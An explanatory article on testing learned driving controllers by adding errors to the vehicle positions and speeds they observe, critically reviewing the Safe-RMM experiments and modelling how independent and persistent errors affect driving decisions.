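# Testing learned driving controllers with errors in the vehicle states they observe

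## What a driving controller observes and where errors enter

An automated vehicle repeats a short cycle, typically about ten times a second. Software estimates what is around the vehicle, and a driving controller uses that estimate to choose how to steer, accelerate or brake. In many systems the estimate is a list of nearby vehicles with a position and a speed for each, and the list can be wrong. A car 30 metres ahead may be listed at 33 metres or be missing. Researchers study the effects of such errors by adding them to the list on purpose, nearly always in simulation, and recording how the vehicle drives.

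The ego vehicle is the one whose controller is under test. Here the controller is a learned policy, a neural network that turns an observation into an action. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the two main ways of training one. In imitation learning, the network copies the recorded choices of expert drivers. The method's known weakness is that small deviations add up until the vehicle is in a situation the recordings do not contain. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and is adjusted to increase its reward for good driving. Because it learns by trial and error, this mostly happens in a simulator. With either method, nobody can tell by inspecting the finished network how it will respond to a position that is three metres out, so it has to be tested.

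Some of this work concerns connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which exchange state information by radio but share the road with human-driven vehicles that send nothing. In *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023), each CAV receives its own state, the states that neighbouring CAVs report, and the location and velocity of the human-driven vehicles. The data on human-driven vehicles must come from the CAV's own sensors, another CAV or roadside equipment. Errors can therefore enter through a sensor or the radio link.

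### From sensor signal to a list of vehicles

Suppose a car overtakes the ego vehicle on a motorway. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplies the three-dimensional geometry. Cameras supply colours and signs, and radar supplies speed and keeps working in rain, fog and dust. Errors at this stage have physical causes. A lorry can hide the car, and raindrops can reflect enough laser light to form a clump of points where there is no object.

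The next stage is detection. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes this stage for an open-source driving system used on real vehicles. The default detector is a neural network that turns lidar measurements into boxes, each with a position, size, heading and class, such as car or pedestrian. It covers a square that extends 76.8 metres from the vehicle in each direction, so it cannot detect the overtaking car until the car enters that square. It also scores every box and discards those below 0.35. If the car is half hidden and its box scores 0.34, the car will be absent from the output, which is called a missed detection. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) sorts perception errors into four kinds. Software can miss an object or detect one that isn't there, give it the wrong class, or get its position, size or other measurements wrong, and any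 of these errors can change from moment to moment.

Old data also causes errors. A car at 30 m/s covers three metres in a tenth of a second, so a position that old is three metres out unless later software corrects it. One of Autoware's optional detectors combines lidar with cameras, and when a camera stops sending, the detector keeps using that camera's last image, however old.

A tracker then links the boxes from successive moments, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. The simple tracker in Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, assumes that every car keeps its velocity. It matches a new box to an existing track if the two are within two metres of each other, and it deletes a track after one second without a match. This keeps a car in the list when the detector misses it for a single frame, but it can also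 introduce errors. If the car brakes while the detector has lost it, the track continues at the old speed and places the car too far ahead. If the car then reappears more than two metres from its track, the tracker starts a second one, and the list can contain the same car twice for up to a second. When a tracker infers velocity from changes in position, jumps in the measured position also make the estimated speed jump.

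What comes out is a table. highway-env's *Observations*, the documentation of a small driving simulator, gives this example, in which the last row could be the overtaking car shortly after it has passed:

| Vehicle | Position along road (m) | Speed along road (m/s) | Position across road (m) | Speed across road (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | 5.0 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Vehicle 1 | −10.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
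| Vehicle 2 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Last vehicle | 22.2 | 18.0 | 10.5 | 0.5 |

The controller observes vehicles as a table with a fixed number of rows, one per vehicle. A row might describe a car that is 17.2 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and pulling away at 3 m/s. Zeros fill the unused rows, so a missed detection appears as a row of zeros. A "presence" column holds 1 for a real vehicle and 0 for a placeholder, so that the network can tell an empty row from a car at position zero.

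### The basic model

Write *s* for the true state, meaning the actual positions and speeds, and *ŝ* for the observed state, the values in the table. The state error *e* is the difference between them, for one vehicle at one time step:

*ŝ* = *s* + *e*

The controller chooses its action from the observed state *ŝ*, but the next state depends on that action and the true state *s*. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) bases a formal theory on this difference, in which *ŝ* is an altered observation of *s*.

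To work through one step, we can replace the network with a crude rule. The rule brakes at 1 m/s² if the ego vehicle would cover the gap to the car ahead in less than two seconds at its current speed, and otherwise accelerates at 1 m/s². The ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s, and the car that overtook it has pulled in 38 metres ahead and slowed to 18 m/s. The true gap is 38/20 = 1.9 seconds, so the right action is to brake. A state error of +3 metres in the other car's position makes the observed gap 41 metres, or 2.05 seconds, so the ego vehicle accelerates. A tenth of a second later, it has travelled 2.005 metres and the other car 1.8 metres, which leaves a true gap of 37.795 metres. If the ego vehicle had braked, the gap would be 37.805 metres, one centimetre longer, and its speed would be 0.2 m/s lower.

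The next observation is based on the true gap of 37.795 metres, not the mistaken 41. If the error stays at +3 metres, the rule then computes 2.03, 2.01 and 1.99 seconds, and the ego vehicle brakes in the fourth step. It does so because the observations, despite the error, still reflect the real increase in its speed and the real decrease in the gap. A learned policy might not recover in this way, and the time available may be shorter than three steps.

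Adding an error to a vehicle's state represents a shifted position well but a missing car poorly, so Sadeghi and colleagues use a separate on-off switch to delete a vehicle from the list, in addition to position and heading errors. The model also leaves open which vehicles' states contain errors. In the CAV work of Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, the ego vehicle observes its own state exactly, and only its observations of other vehicles contain errors, each within a fixed limit. This assumption is convenient but somewhat generous, since satellite positioning also has errors. The 2020 theory paper opens with the example of a car that misjudges its own location and drives into a wall.

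An error can also spread between CAVs. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, describe a case in which one vehicle misjudges the position of a second and slows down to yield to it. A third vehicle, whose policy learned to expect the first one to keep its speed, then faces a situation that its training did not cover, even if its own observation is accurate.

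### Closed-loop tests, open-loop tests and simulators

The recovery in the fourth step can appear only in a closed-loop test, where the controller's actions change what it observes next. In an open-loop test, the ego vehicle follows a recorded drive regardless of the controller's output, and the tester measures how far that output differs from what the human driver did. This would reveal the mistaken acceleration but not whether it led to a crash.

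The term "closed-loop" has more than one meaning. Karnchanachari and colleagues use it for simulations in which the ego vehicle moves freely among either replayed or reactive traffic. Replayed traffic repeats its recorded movements, so a car behind may drive into an ego vehicle that brakes where the human driver did not. Reactive traffic follows a simple car-following formula and produces fewer of these false collisions, though pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recordings. Waymo reserves the term for simulations in which the traffic reacts. Yun, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning*, call even the reactive version "pseudo-closed-loop" because it leaves out the delays of a real vehicle's computer. The learned planner they measured took over 300 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor, while the usual limit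 is 100. At 20 m/s a vehicle travels six metres in 300 milliseconds, which is more than many of the position errors that testers inject.

Three simulators recur in this literature:

- CARLA is an open-source simulator that renders a three-dimensional town along with the camera and lidar data a car in it would record. The version that @MattRoweEAIF (2025), in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, announced can also re-render scenes reconstructed from real sensor recordings.
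- highway-env skips the rendering of sensors in its default setting and hands the controller a table like the one above.
- nuPlan starts from 1,282 hours of real driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

The positions in the nuPlan dataset contain unusually little error. The software that extracted them didn't have to run in real time and could use both earlier and later parts of each recording. The dataset also excludes night driving and heavy rain. A controller that does well on nuPlan has therefore been exposed to very little state error, unless a tester added some.

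### Four places to intervene

A tester who wants to disturb a driving system can do so at four points in the cycle.

The earliest point where errors can enter is the raw sensor data. An altered camera image or lidar scan passes through the whole perception chain, including the detector and tracker, and some researchers have tested real cars this way. The method is demanding in simulation. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that a synthetic camera has to produce images at the resolution and rate of the physical one, and that perception software that works on real images may behave differently on rendered ones.

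The second point is the observed state, where the tester adds *e* to the list and leaves everything else alone.

Errors can also enter as commands travel from the controller to the wheels. The controller observes the correct state and chooses a good action, but the vehicle does something slightly different, such as braking at 2 m/s² after a command for 3 m/s². A slippery road has much the same effect.

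A driving controller can also fail because of how other traffic behaves. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained a lead car, within limits on its speed and acceleration, to make the car behind it crash. They did not alter the follower's observations. They tested two learned controllers, each with a target gap of two seconds. Neither had crashed in ten hours of earlier tests with hand-designed manoeuvres. Against the trained lead car, over 50,000 episodes each, the imitation-learning controller crashed 11,227 times and the reinforcement-learning controller 16 times.

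Kuutti and colleagues argue that each of those crashes exposes a weakness in the policy, because the policy had correct information. The claim is a little too strong, since some episodes ran on slippery roads and the controllers could not observe the friction. Crashes under state errors are harder to attribute. If the list wrongly puts a stopped car in the next lane, even a flawless driver relying only on that list would hit it. A tester therefore needs a way to tell whether the policy was at fault or the error was too large for any policy to avoid a crash.

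### Why testers choose state errors, and where the method stops

State errors are popular mainly because they are easy to simulate. Adding three metres to an observed value requires no rendering or perception software, so a tester can run thousands of drives on modest hardware and repeat any of them exactly. The method also doesn't depend on the sensor, since the same three-metre error can represent a lidar fault, an old camera image or a bad radio message. Piazzoni and colleagues cite an argument that photorealism is unnecessary as long as the errors in the controller's input have the same distribution as those in its real input. That condition is hard to meet, and in many tests the experimenter simply picks the errors. Perception error models, which are statistical models fitted to a given perception system, are meant to base the errors on measurements instead.

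The method adds errors to a list of vehicle states, so it requires a controller that takes such a list as input. An end-to-end controller instead maps raw camera images directly to a path or to steering commands, and Sadeghi and colleagues explicitly exclude such systems from their method. These systems make up a growing part of the industry. Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and a Waymo executive told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that competitors increasingly rely on single systems of this type.

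Waymo's design falls in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a perception network that passes on explicit objects together with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers whose meaning the network learned in training. Changing a car's recorded location in the object list would leave the embeddings unchanged, so the two would conflict in a way that a real sensor fault might not cause.

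Autoware still uses the list-reading design. According to Autoware's *Planning*, its standard rule-based planner receives unclassified obstacle points as well as the list of objects, so it can still register a car that the detector misses as an obstacle. Its learned planner takes tracked objects, traffic signals, a map and a route. Autoware lists no camera images or lidar points among the learned planner's inputs, so that planner cannot observe a car that is missing from the list.

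## A test with random errors, errors over time and errors on chosen vehicles

Safe-RMM is a controller for groups of connected autonomous vehicles. Zhang and colleagues, who assume that each vehicle knows its own state exactly, as noted above, first posted the work in September 2023 and replaced much of the experiment in a revision a year later. The revised study ran five controllers through the same traffic, once without state errors and then with random, persistent and targeted errors. Testing all three kinds in one experiment makes it a useful first case, but the comparison between them partly fails, for a reason that is easy to miss in the results.

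The study appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025. Miao and Han (2025) described it again in *5G-enabled Safe and Robust Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for CAV Coordination*, their final report to the US Department of Transportation, which helped fund the study. The results date from 2024 or earlier.

### Two scenes and five controllers

Both scenes ran in the CARLA simulator. In the intersection scene, three CAVs cross while two human-driven cars cross from the sides at about 10 m/s. The simulator moves the human-driven cars too, and they do not cooperate. A CAV can hit one of these cars or be hit in the side by one, and the CAVs must also keep clear of each other.

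On the highway, three CAVs start behind three human-driven cars. Those cars stay in their lanes at 7 to 9 m/s, except for one, picked at random, that stops and starts. A speed of 9 m/s is about 32 km/h, which is more typical of a city street than a highway.

Most of the controllers have two levels. A learned policy picks a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a conventional controller works out the steering and acceleration. The study uses two kinds of conventional controller. A PID controller corrects the vehicle's speed and path based on how far they are from their targets, how long they have been off, and how fast the gap is changing. Model predictive control plans a short stretch of driving within set constraints, carries out the first part and then plans again.

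| Controller | What picks the manoeuvre | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RMM | Learned policy with worst-case training | Model predictive control with a robust safety condition |
| Safe-MM | Learned policy without worst-case training | As in Safe-RMM |
| MCP | Learned policy | PID controller with a safety filter |
| MP | Learned policy | PID controller, no safety filter |
| RULE | Hand-written rules | Robust model predictive control |

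The robust safety condition keeps an extra margin for state errors up to a fixed bound, and worst-case training teaches the policy to account for how badly an action could turn out if the observation were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained Safe-RMM, Safe-MM and MCP for 200 episodes in each scene, with no state errors. They then tested all five controllers for 50 episodes in each combination of scene and error condition, for a total of 2,000 test episodes.

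Two hundred episodes is very little for reinforcement learning. If episodes lasted 200 steps, as in the 2023 version, a policy would have had 40,000 steps of practice per scene. It is also unclear how MP was produced, because Miao and Han list three trained models and then mention MP as an addition to them. If MP is the MCP policy with its filter switched off, it learned to drive with a filter that would catch its mistakes and then had to drive without one. It would then be a poor substitute for a policy trained without a filter from the start.

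### The three error models

The errors have these definitions:

- **Random error:** a number drawn uniformly between −3 and 3.
- **Error over time:** a consistent value, positive or negative, with a size of about 3.5 to 5.5. It affects the observation of every other car for a period of the episode.
- **Error on target vehicles:** a consistent value of the same size. It affects the observation of a random subset of the cars for the whole episode.

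The random errors are independent, while the errors over time and the errors on chosen vehicles are persistent. The errors on chosen vehicles are also targeted, but only in the weak sense that they affect only some cars. The test picks these cars at random and does not search for the one whose misplacement would do the most damage.

Position and speed receive the same number. An error of +4.5 therefore puts a car 4.5 metres further along and also makes it 4.5 m/s faster, and this pairing makes the errors more serious than the position figure alone suggests. Take a car that is 20 metres from the point where its path crosses the ego vehicle's, travelling at 10 m/s. It will get there in two seconds. If the error lies along its direction of travel, the ego vehicle would calculate the following:

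| Error (m and m/s) | Observed distance (m) | Observed speed (m/s) | Calculated arrival (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | 24.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| −1.7 | 21.7 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| +1.7 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| +4.5 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 1.1 |

Suppose the ego vehicle needs three seconds to clear the junction. It should wait, and with an error of −1.7 it still would. With an error of −4.5 it would go, and the other car would arrive while the ego vehicle was still in the junction. The two positive errors would only give it more reason to wait.

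The sign of the error also matters in ordinary following. A positive error on the car ahead can make the ego vehicle speed up, as in the earlier two-second example, while a negative one makes it brake unnecessarily. If the two signs are equally likely, about half of the persistent errors on a car ahead make the ego vehicle more cautious, so there is no reason to expect every state error to add collisions.

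The notation does not fully specify the errors. A car's position on the road has two coordinates, but the error is given as a single number, so it could apply along the road, across it or both. The random error is presumably drawn afresh for each car at each step, since otherwise the contrast with "consistent" values would make little sense, but the formula gives only the range. For the persistent errors, the 2023 version sets a base value and places each error within half a unit of it. Each error could be drawn once and kept throughout, or it could vary slightly from step to step. It is also unclear whether each affected car has its own base value or all of them share one, which would shift the traffic as a whole in one direction.

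The length of the period and the size of the subset are also unspecified, and both could matter a good deal. An error that ends before the CAVs reach the junction may have no effect. Each CAV shares the intersection with only four other vehicles and the highway with five, so a random subset may not include the car that stops suddenly. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess all of these details or obtain the code.

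### The collision counts

Safe-RMM and Safe-MM had no collisions in any condition. MP, the policy without a safety filter, had 33 collisions in 50 intersection episodes with no state error, 41 with random errors, and 36 and 30 with the two kinds of persistent error.

In the same junction with the same errors, MP had 30 to 41 collisions, while Safe-RMM and Safe-MM had none. That gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance over 50 episodes, so it must come from something that Safe-RMM and Safe-MM share and MP lacks.

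The results reveal much less about the effects of the errors. MP's collision count rose by eight with random errors, rose by three with one kind of persistent error and fell by three with the other. Changes of three in 50 episodes could easily be chance, and even the rise of eight is not far outside what chance would produce. MP was also poorly suited to comparing the errors. It crashed so often with perfect information that state errors were plainly not its main problem, and an error in another car's position may only have replaced one crash with another. A controller that never crashes is also unsuitable, because its results can't show which error causes the most trouble. A controller with perhaps five collisions in the error-free condition would have been more informative than either.

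The collision counts also don't distinguish the two designs of Zhang and colleagues, since both had none. Safe-MM omits the worst-case training, so the counts are no evidence that this training prevented any collisions. The absence of collisions is due to the parts that the two designs share, above all the lower-level controller with its safety condition. MP has a different controller and no filter, so a comparison with MP alone cannot show how much each of these differences contributed.

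### Size and persistence change together

Comparing the columns cannot show whether errors that persist are worse than errors that come and go, because the persistent errors are also larger.

The typical size of a random quantity centred on zero is usually measured by its root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared value. For a uniform draw between −3 and 3, this is 3/√3, or about 1.73. The persistent errors have a typical size of about 4.5, which is 2.6 times as large. The two ranges of sizes do not overlap, since the largest possible random error is 3 and the smallest persistent one is about 3.5.

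MP had fewer collisions under the larger, persistent errors than under the random ones. This doesn't show that persistence is harmless, because the effects of size, duration and sign may have cancelled out, and the counts are too noisy to tell. If MP had crashed much more often with persistent errors, their size alone could have explained it. In the junction example above, the change from −1.7 to −4.5 was enough to turn a correct decision to wait into a wrong decision to go, without any persistence.

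Comparing the two persistent conditions raises a similar problem. One affects every car for part of the episode and the other affects some cars for all of it, so they differ in both the number of cars and the duration. If one had produced clearly more collisions, the test could not have shown whether the extra cars or the extra time caused them.

The experiment could easily have included two more conditions, so that it tested small and large errors in both brief and persistent form. Drawing one value between −3 and 3 at the start of an episode and holding it to the end would give a persistent error of the same typical size as the random one. Drawing a new value of size 3.5 to 5.5, with a newly drawn sign, at every step would give the large error without the persistence.

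### The 2023 results look different

The version of the study that Zhang and colleagues posted in September 2023 used three controllers, and all three had a safety filter. One filter was ordinary and took the observed state at face value. The second was robust, with a margin for errors. The third controller combined the robust filter with worst-case training. The random error lay between −2 and 2, and the persistent errors could reach a size of about 11. Converted from percentages, the numbers of test episodes with a collision, out of 50, were:

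| Scene and error | Ordinary filter | Robust filter | Robust filter and worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, random | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Intersection, over time | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| Intersection, target vehicles | 18 | 13 | 6 |
| Highway, random | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Highway, over time | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Highway, target vehicles | 14 | 0 | 0 |

In this test, the kind of error does seem to matter. With the ordinary filter, collisions at the intersection rose from 6 with random errors to 16 and 18 with the two kinds of persistent error, and on the highway they rose from none to 6 and 14. This is the best evidence in either version that persistent errors do more harm. But the size of the errors is confounded with their persistence even more than in the revision, because a persistent error could be more than five times the largest random one. Zhang and colleagues attributed the ordinary filter's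 failures to errors that were stronger, more consistent and more targeted. That description is fair, but the test cannot separate the three causes.

In the highway column, the ordinary filter did worse when the errors affected only target vehicles (14) than when every car was misplaced for a time (6), although the errors were the same size. Duration may have mattered more than the number of cars. Another possible explanation is that an error on all cars at once leaves their relative positions intact, if they share a base value, while an error on only some cars changes those positions. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

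The 2023 tests did not include one without errors, and their traffic was harder than in training. On the highway, the middle human-driven car would brake suddenly to 3 or 4 m/s, which it had never done in training. At the intersection, the crossing cars' speeds ranged from 7.5 to 12.5 m/s instead of 9 to 11. Some of the collisions in the table may therefore have come from unfamiliar traffic, with the state errors contributing little. The revision fixed this by adding a condition without errors, in which MP had 33 collisions that state errors could not have caused.

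The full system had 6 to 8 collisions at the intersection in 2023 and none in 2024. Safe-RMM's new lower-level controller may well account for the improvement, but the largest persistent errors also shrank by about half between the two versions, from roughly 11 to 5.5. The 2024 result therefore applies to errors of up to about 5.5 metres and 5.5 m/s, and does not show how Safe-RMM would have performed with the larger errors used to test its predecessor.

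### What the errors cost in efficiency

A controller can avoid every collision by hardly moving, so Zhang and colleagues also scored efficiency. The score adds up the rewards for speed and for progress towards the destination, and leaves out collisions and other safety penalties. The sum is discounted, so later rewards count for less. The 2023 version used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps into an episode counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A delay near the end of a trip therefore barely changes the score, and a percentage change in the score does not mean the same percentage change in travel time.

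The rule-based planner scored 6 to 13% lower with state errors than without them. For a cautious controller, the score is more sensitive to these errors than a collision count is, because errors that cause no crash can still make the vehicle brake for a car that is further away than it seems, or wait for a gap that is already there.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Safe-RMM did best on both efficiency and safety when there were errors. But Safe-MM matched it on collisions, so these tests could show a benefit from worst-case training only in efficiency. That is a respectable benefit, but not the protection against crashes that the word "robust" suggests.

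The 2023 results show why it helps to consider collisions and return separately. With random errors at the intersection, the ordinary filter had the fewest collisions of the three controllers but also the lowest overall return, at −358.5, compared with −232.8 for the full system and −162.2 for the robust filter alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to conservative driving the policy learned in training. With persistent errors, that caution no longer helped, and the ordinary filter had 16 and 18 collisions.

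### Later tests by the same groups

The researchers, mainly at the University of Connecticut and Boston University, continued this work in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025). The main source of error in this paper is the radio link. The group measured the radio delays between small physical cars, included them in the training in CARLA, and then moved the trained policies to the cars without further training.

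Safe-RMM, one of the baselines, makes no allowance for delay. It had 15 collisions in 50 highway episodes when the states of neighbouring vehicles arrived two steps late. It had none in the earlier tests, although the two highway tests may not have been equally hard.

A late message causes a state error that depends on how the other car is moving. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and a car travels at 8 m/s, a position that is two steps old is 1.6 metres behind the true one, well below the 4.5 metres of error that Safe-RMM had tolerated. The error lasts as long as the delay does. It always points backwards along the car's path, so a car ahead looks closer than it is, which is harmless, while a car coming up from behind looks further away. The reported speed is correct until the other car brakes, and then it is too high, just when it matters most. Neither the random nor the consistent errors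 of the earlier study depend on what the other car is doing. This difference may partly explain why a smaller error was followed by more collisions, but that is a guess, because Smith and colleagues did not run the three older error models alongside the delay.

An earlier version of the same paper repeated the comparison with and without a safety filter. Over 50 simulated highway episodes, the full system had no collisions and the variant without a filter had 42. A third variant kept the filter but still had 28, so the filter alone did not prevent all collisions. The notes to the results say this variant had no communication delay, but the discussion implies that it had no communication at all, which would better explain the 28 collisions.

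The physical tests used one-tenth-scale cars that estimated their own state with lidar, a depth camera and motion sensors. On a three-lane track with zero, one and two obstacles, the full system took 34.2 to 36.1 seconds and had no collisions. Without the filter, the cars took only 31.8 to 33.0 seconds but had one, two and three collisions respectively. Without radio, they took 36.7 to 38.5 seconds and had zero, one and one collisions. In the current version of the paper, Safe-RMM also crashed on the small cars when there were obstacles. The state errors in these runs came from real sensors and a real radio link. Their size is unknown, so the runs cannot be compared with the simulated tests by size of error.

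In another branch of the work, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, trained vehicles to choose among a set of driving skills and to carry out each one within safety constraints. They tested the method in the MetaDrive simulator on five road layouts, where vehicles appeared at random points and a replacement arrived as soon as one finished or crashed. Success rates were at least 95%. Each vehicle could observe only part of the traffic, but the safety constraints treated those observations as exact. Ahmad and colleagues note that robust versions of their constraints could handle an inaccurate model of how the vehicles move, but they did not test the method with errors in the observed positions or speeds.

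## Errors drawn afresh at each step and errors that persist

In the Safe-RMM tests, the errors that persisted were larger than the errors drawn afresh at each step, so the results could not separate the effect of duration from that of size. Simple arithmetic shows that duration should matter for at least some driving decisions, and experiments with other driving systems mostly support this. Even so, many tests of learned controllers use only errors drawn afresh at each step.

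### Five ways an error can behave over time

In the formulas below, *e*ₜ is the state error at time step *t*, σ is its typical size, and *z*ₜ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation one, drawn afresh at each step.

| Kind of error | Formula | A possible physical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Independent error | *e*ₜ = σ*z*ₜ | Random scatter in the laser returns from a car |
| Constant bias | *e*ₜ = *b* | A sensor mounted slightly out of line |
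| Slow drift | *e*ₜ = φ*e*ₜ₋₁ + √(1 − φ²) σ*z*ₜ | A lorry coming gradually into view, so that its estimated centre shifts |
| Frozen value | *e*ₜ = last value received − *s*ₜ | A camera or radio link that stops sending |
| Run of missed detections | The vehicle switches between "detected" and "missing" with fixed probabilities | A parked van that hides a car for several seconds |

A very small fault can cause a constant bias. A lidar that points one degree to the side places a car 50 metres ahead about 0.9 metres out of position in every frame until someone recalibrates the sensor. Formal treatments of robustness sometimes simplify the problem by holding each error fixed for all steps.

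For slow drift, φ sets how much of the last error carries over to the next step. At φ = 0 the errors are independent, and as φ approaches 1 they become almost constant. The factor √(1 − φ²) keeps the typical size at σ for every value of φ, so a tester can change how long the errors last without changing how large they are. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. Its continuous-time version is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

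d*e* = −(*e*/τ) d*t* + σ√(2/τ) d*W*

Here d*W* is a small random change, and τ is the correlation time, the time it takes for the correlation with the original error to fall to about 37%. At ten steps a second, a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps corresponds to a τ of about 0.95 seconds.

Traffic researchers have used the same process to model human drivers. In *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, a driver's estimate of the distance to the car ahead is the true distance multiplied by exp(*Vw*), where *V* sets the relative size of the error and *w* is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with a typical size of 1. The estimate is never negative, and the error in metres grows with distance. Simulated traffic became less stable as *V* increased.

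The error from a frozen value depends on how the other vehicle moves. If a car is travelling at 8 m/s and its listed position freezes for half a second, the error grows from zero to four metres. If the car is parked, the error stays at zero.

Modeling missed detections requires two probabilities per step, the chance *a* that a detected car goes missing and the chance *b* that a missing car reappears. These define a two-state Markov chain, in which the chances at each step depend only on the current state. In the long run, the car is missing from a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of frames, and each absence lasts 1/*b* frames on average.

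Suppose a visible car goes missing in the next frame with probability *a*, and a missing car reappears in the next frame with probability *b*. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, each frame is an independent draw and the car is missing from 20% of frames. The average absence lasts 1.25 frames, or an eighth of a second at ten frames a second. If *a* is 0.0125 and *b* is 0.05, the car is also missing from 20% of frames, but the average absence lasts two seconds. An ego vehicle closing in at 5 m/s gets about 0.6 metres nearer during the short absence and 10 metres nearer during the long one.

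### What averaging can remove

The random errors in the Safe-RMM tests had a typical size (standard deviation) of 1.73 metres. If the errors are independent and some part of the system averages ten frames, the standard deviation of the average is 1.73/√10, or 0.55 metres. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias of 4.5 metres.

Slow drift falls in between. For a long series of *n* frames, the number of independent frames that would be equally informative is roughly

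*n*(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging 100 frames reduces the error only about as much as averaging five independent ones. The typical error would still be about 0.75 metres, compared with 0.17 metres if the errors were independent. Averaging hardly helps over short periods, since ten frames reduce the typical error only from 1.73 to 1.48 metres.

Errors drawn afresh at each step average out only if some part of the system combines measurements over time. A network that reads only the current table of vehicles has no memory of earlier frames, so it responds to each error in full. A tracker does average, because it combines each new measurement with its previous estimate, but this also makes the remaining errors persist. Suppose a simple tracker for a stationary car keeps 90% of its old estimate and takes 10% from the new measurement. Independent measurement errors of 1.73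 metres then become estimate errors of about 0.4 metres, with a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. A tester who adds independent errors after the tracker is therefore simulating errors that a tracker would normally have smoothed out.

The vehicle itself also does some averaging, because a car's speed and position cannot jump. A simple following rule shows how much. Let the ego vehicle accelerate by 0.25 m/s² for every metre by which the observed gap exceeds the desired gap, plus 1 m/s² for every m/s by which the car ahead is faster. It observes the speeds exactly and updates its acceleration ten times a second. The rule has no memory, but the true gap changes much less under independent errors than under persistent ones of the same size:

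| Error in the observed gap (typical size 1.73 m) | Typical resulting error in the true gap |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 m |
| Slow drift, correlation 0.9 | 0.8 m |
| Constant bias | 1.73 m |

If the observed gap has a constant bias, the ego vehicle settles where the observed gap equals the desired one, so the true gap is off by the full bias. Errors drawn independently at each step mostly cancel before the vehicle has moved far, although passengers would notice the acceleration fluctuating by 0.4 m/s².

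The argument fails for decisions that the vehicle cannot take back, where independent errors are much more dangerous than persistent errors of the same size. For example, an ego vehicle waiting at a junction might pull out as soon as an approaching car appears at least 2.5 metres further away than it is. With errors uniform between −3 and 3 metres, the chance of this is one in twelve in any frame. Over a three-second wait of 30 frames, the chance that the vehicle pulls out at some point is 93% if the simulator draws a new error independently in each frame, but 8% if it draws a single error at the start and holds it.

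Emergency braking is a decision of this kind. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car with rule-based emergency braking and cruise control, and inserted false objects. On the highway, this triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the false object lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The car did not hit anything, but a vehicle close behind could have hit it. One remedy they tested was to brake only for an object that persists for a short time. In the junction example, if a wrong decision required three bad frames in a row, its chance would fall from one in twelve for a single frame to one in 1,728 for any given three frames. This remedy would not protect against an error that persists.

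### Tests with independent errors

Early tests with independent errors gave reassuring results, partly because of how researchers designed them. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained a policy for a simulated motorway, then shifted the observed positions of other cars at each step by ±5% or ±10% of their distance, so up to four metres for a car 40 metres away. They ran 100 one-minute drives for each size of error, with hand-written safety rules that could override the policy. There were no collisions, and the average speed fell only from 19.87 to 19.65 m/s at the larger size. Without the rules, the policy had collided in 2 to 4% of drives even when its observations were exact. They did not report a test with measurement errors and no rules, so these results are weak evidence of how well the learned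 policy itself handles errors.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2020) ran a second early test in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data*, and added errors during training as well. The errors for other cars were uniformly distributed, up to 1 metre in position and 1 km/h in speed. The researchers then scaled up the errors and measured the reward of ten trained policies. Performance changed little until the errors were more than seven times those in training.

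The controller's design helps to explain the result. It ran 40 times a second, so independent errors of up to seven metres average out to about 0.6 metres over one second. The policy also chose changes in acceleration and steering rather than their values, so one bad observation could change the acceleration by at most 0.2 m/s², and the next could reverse that change. Neither feature would have helped against a constant position error of seven metres.

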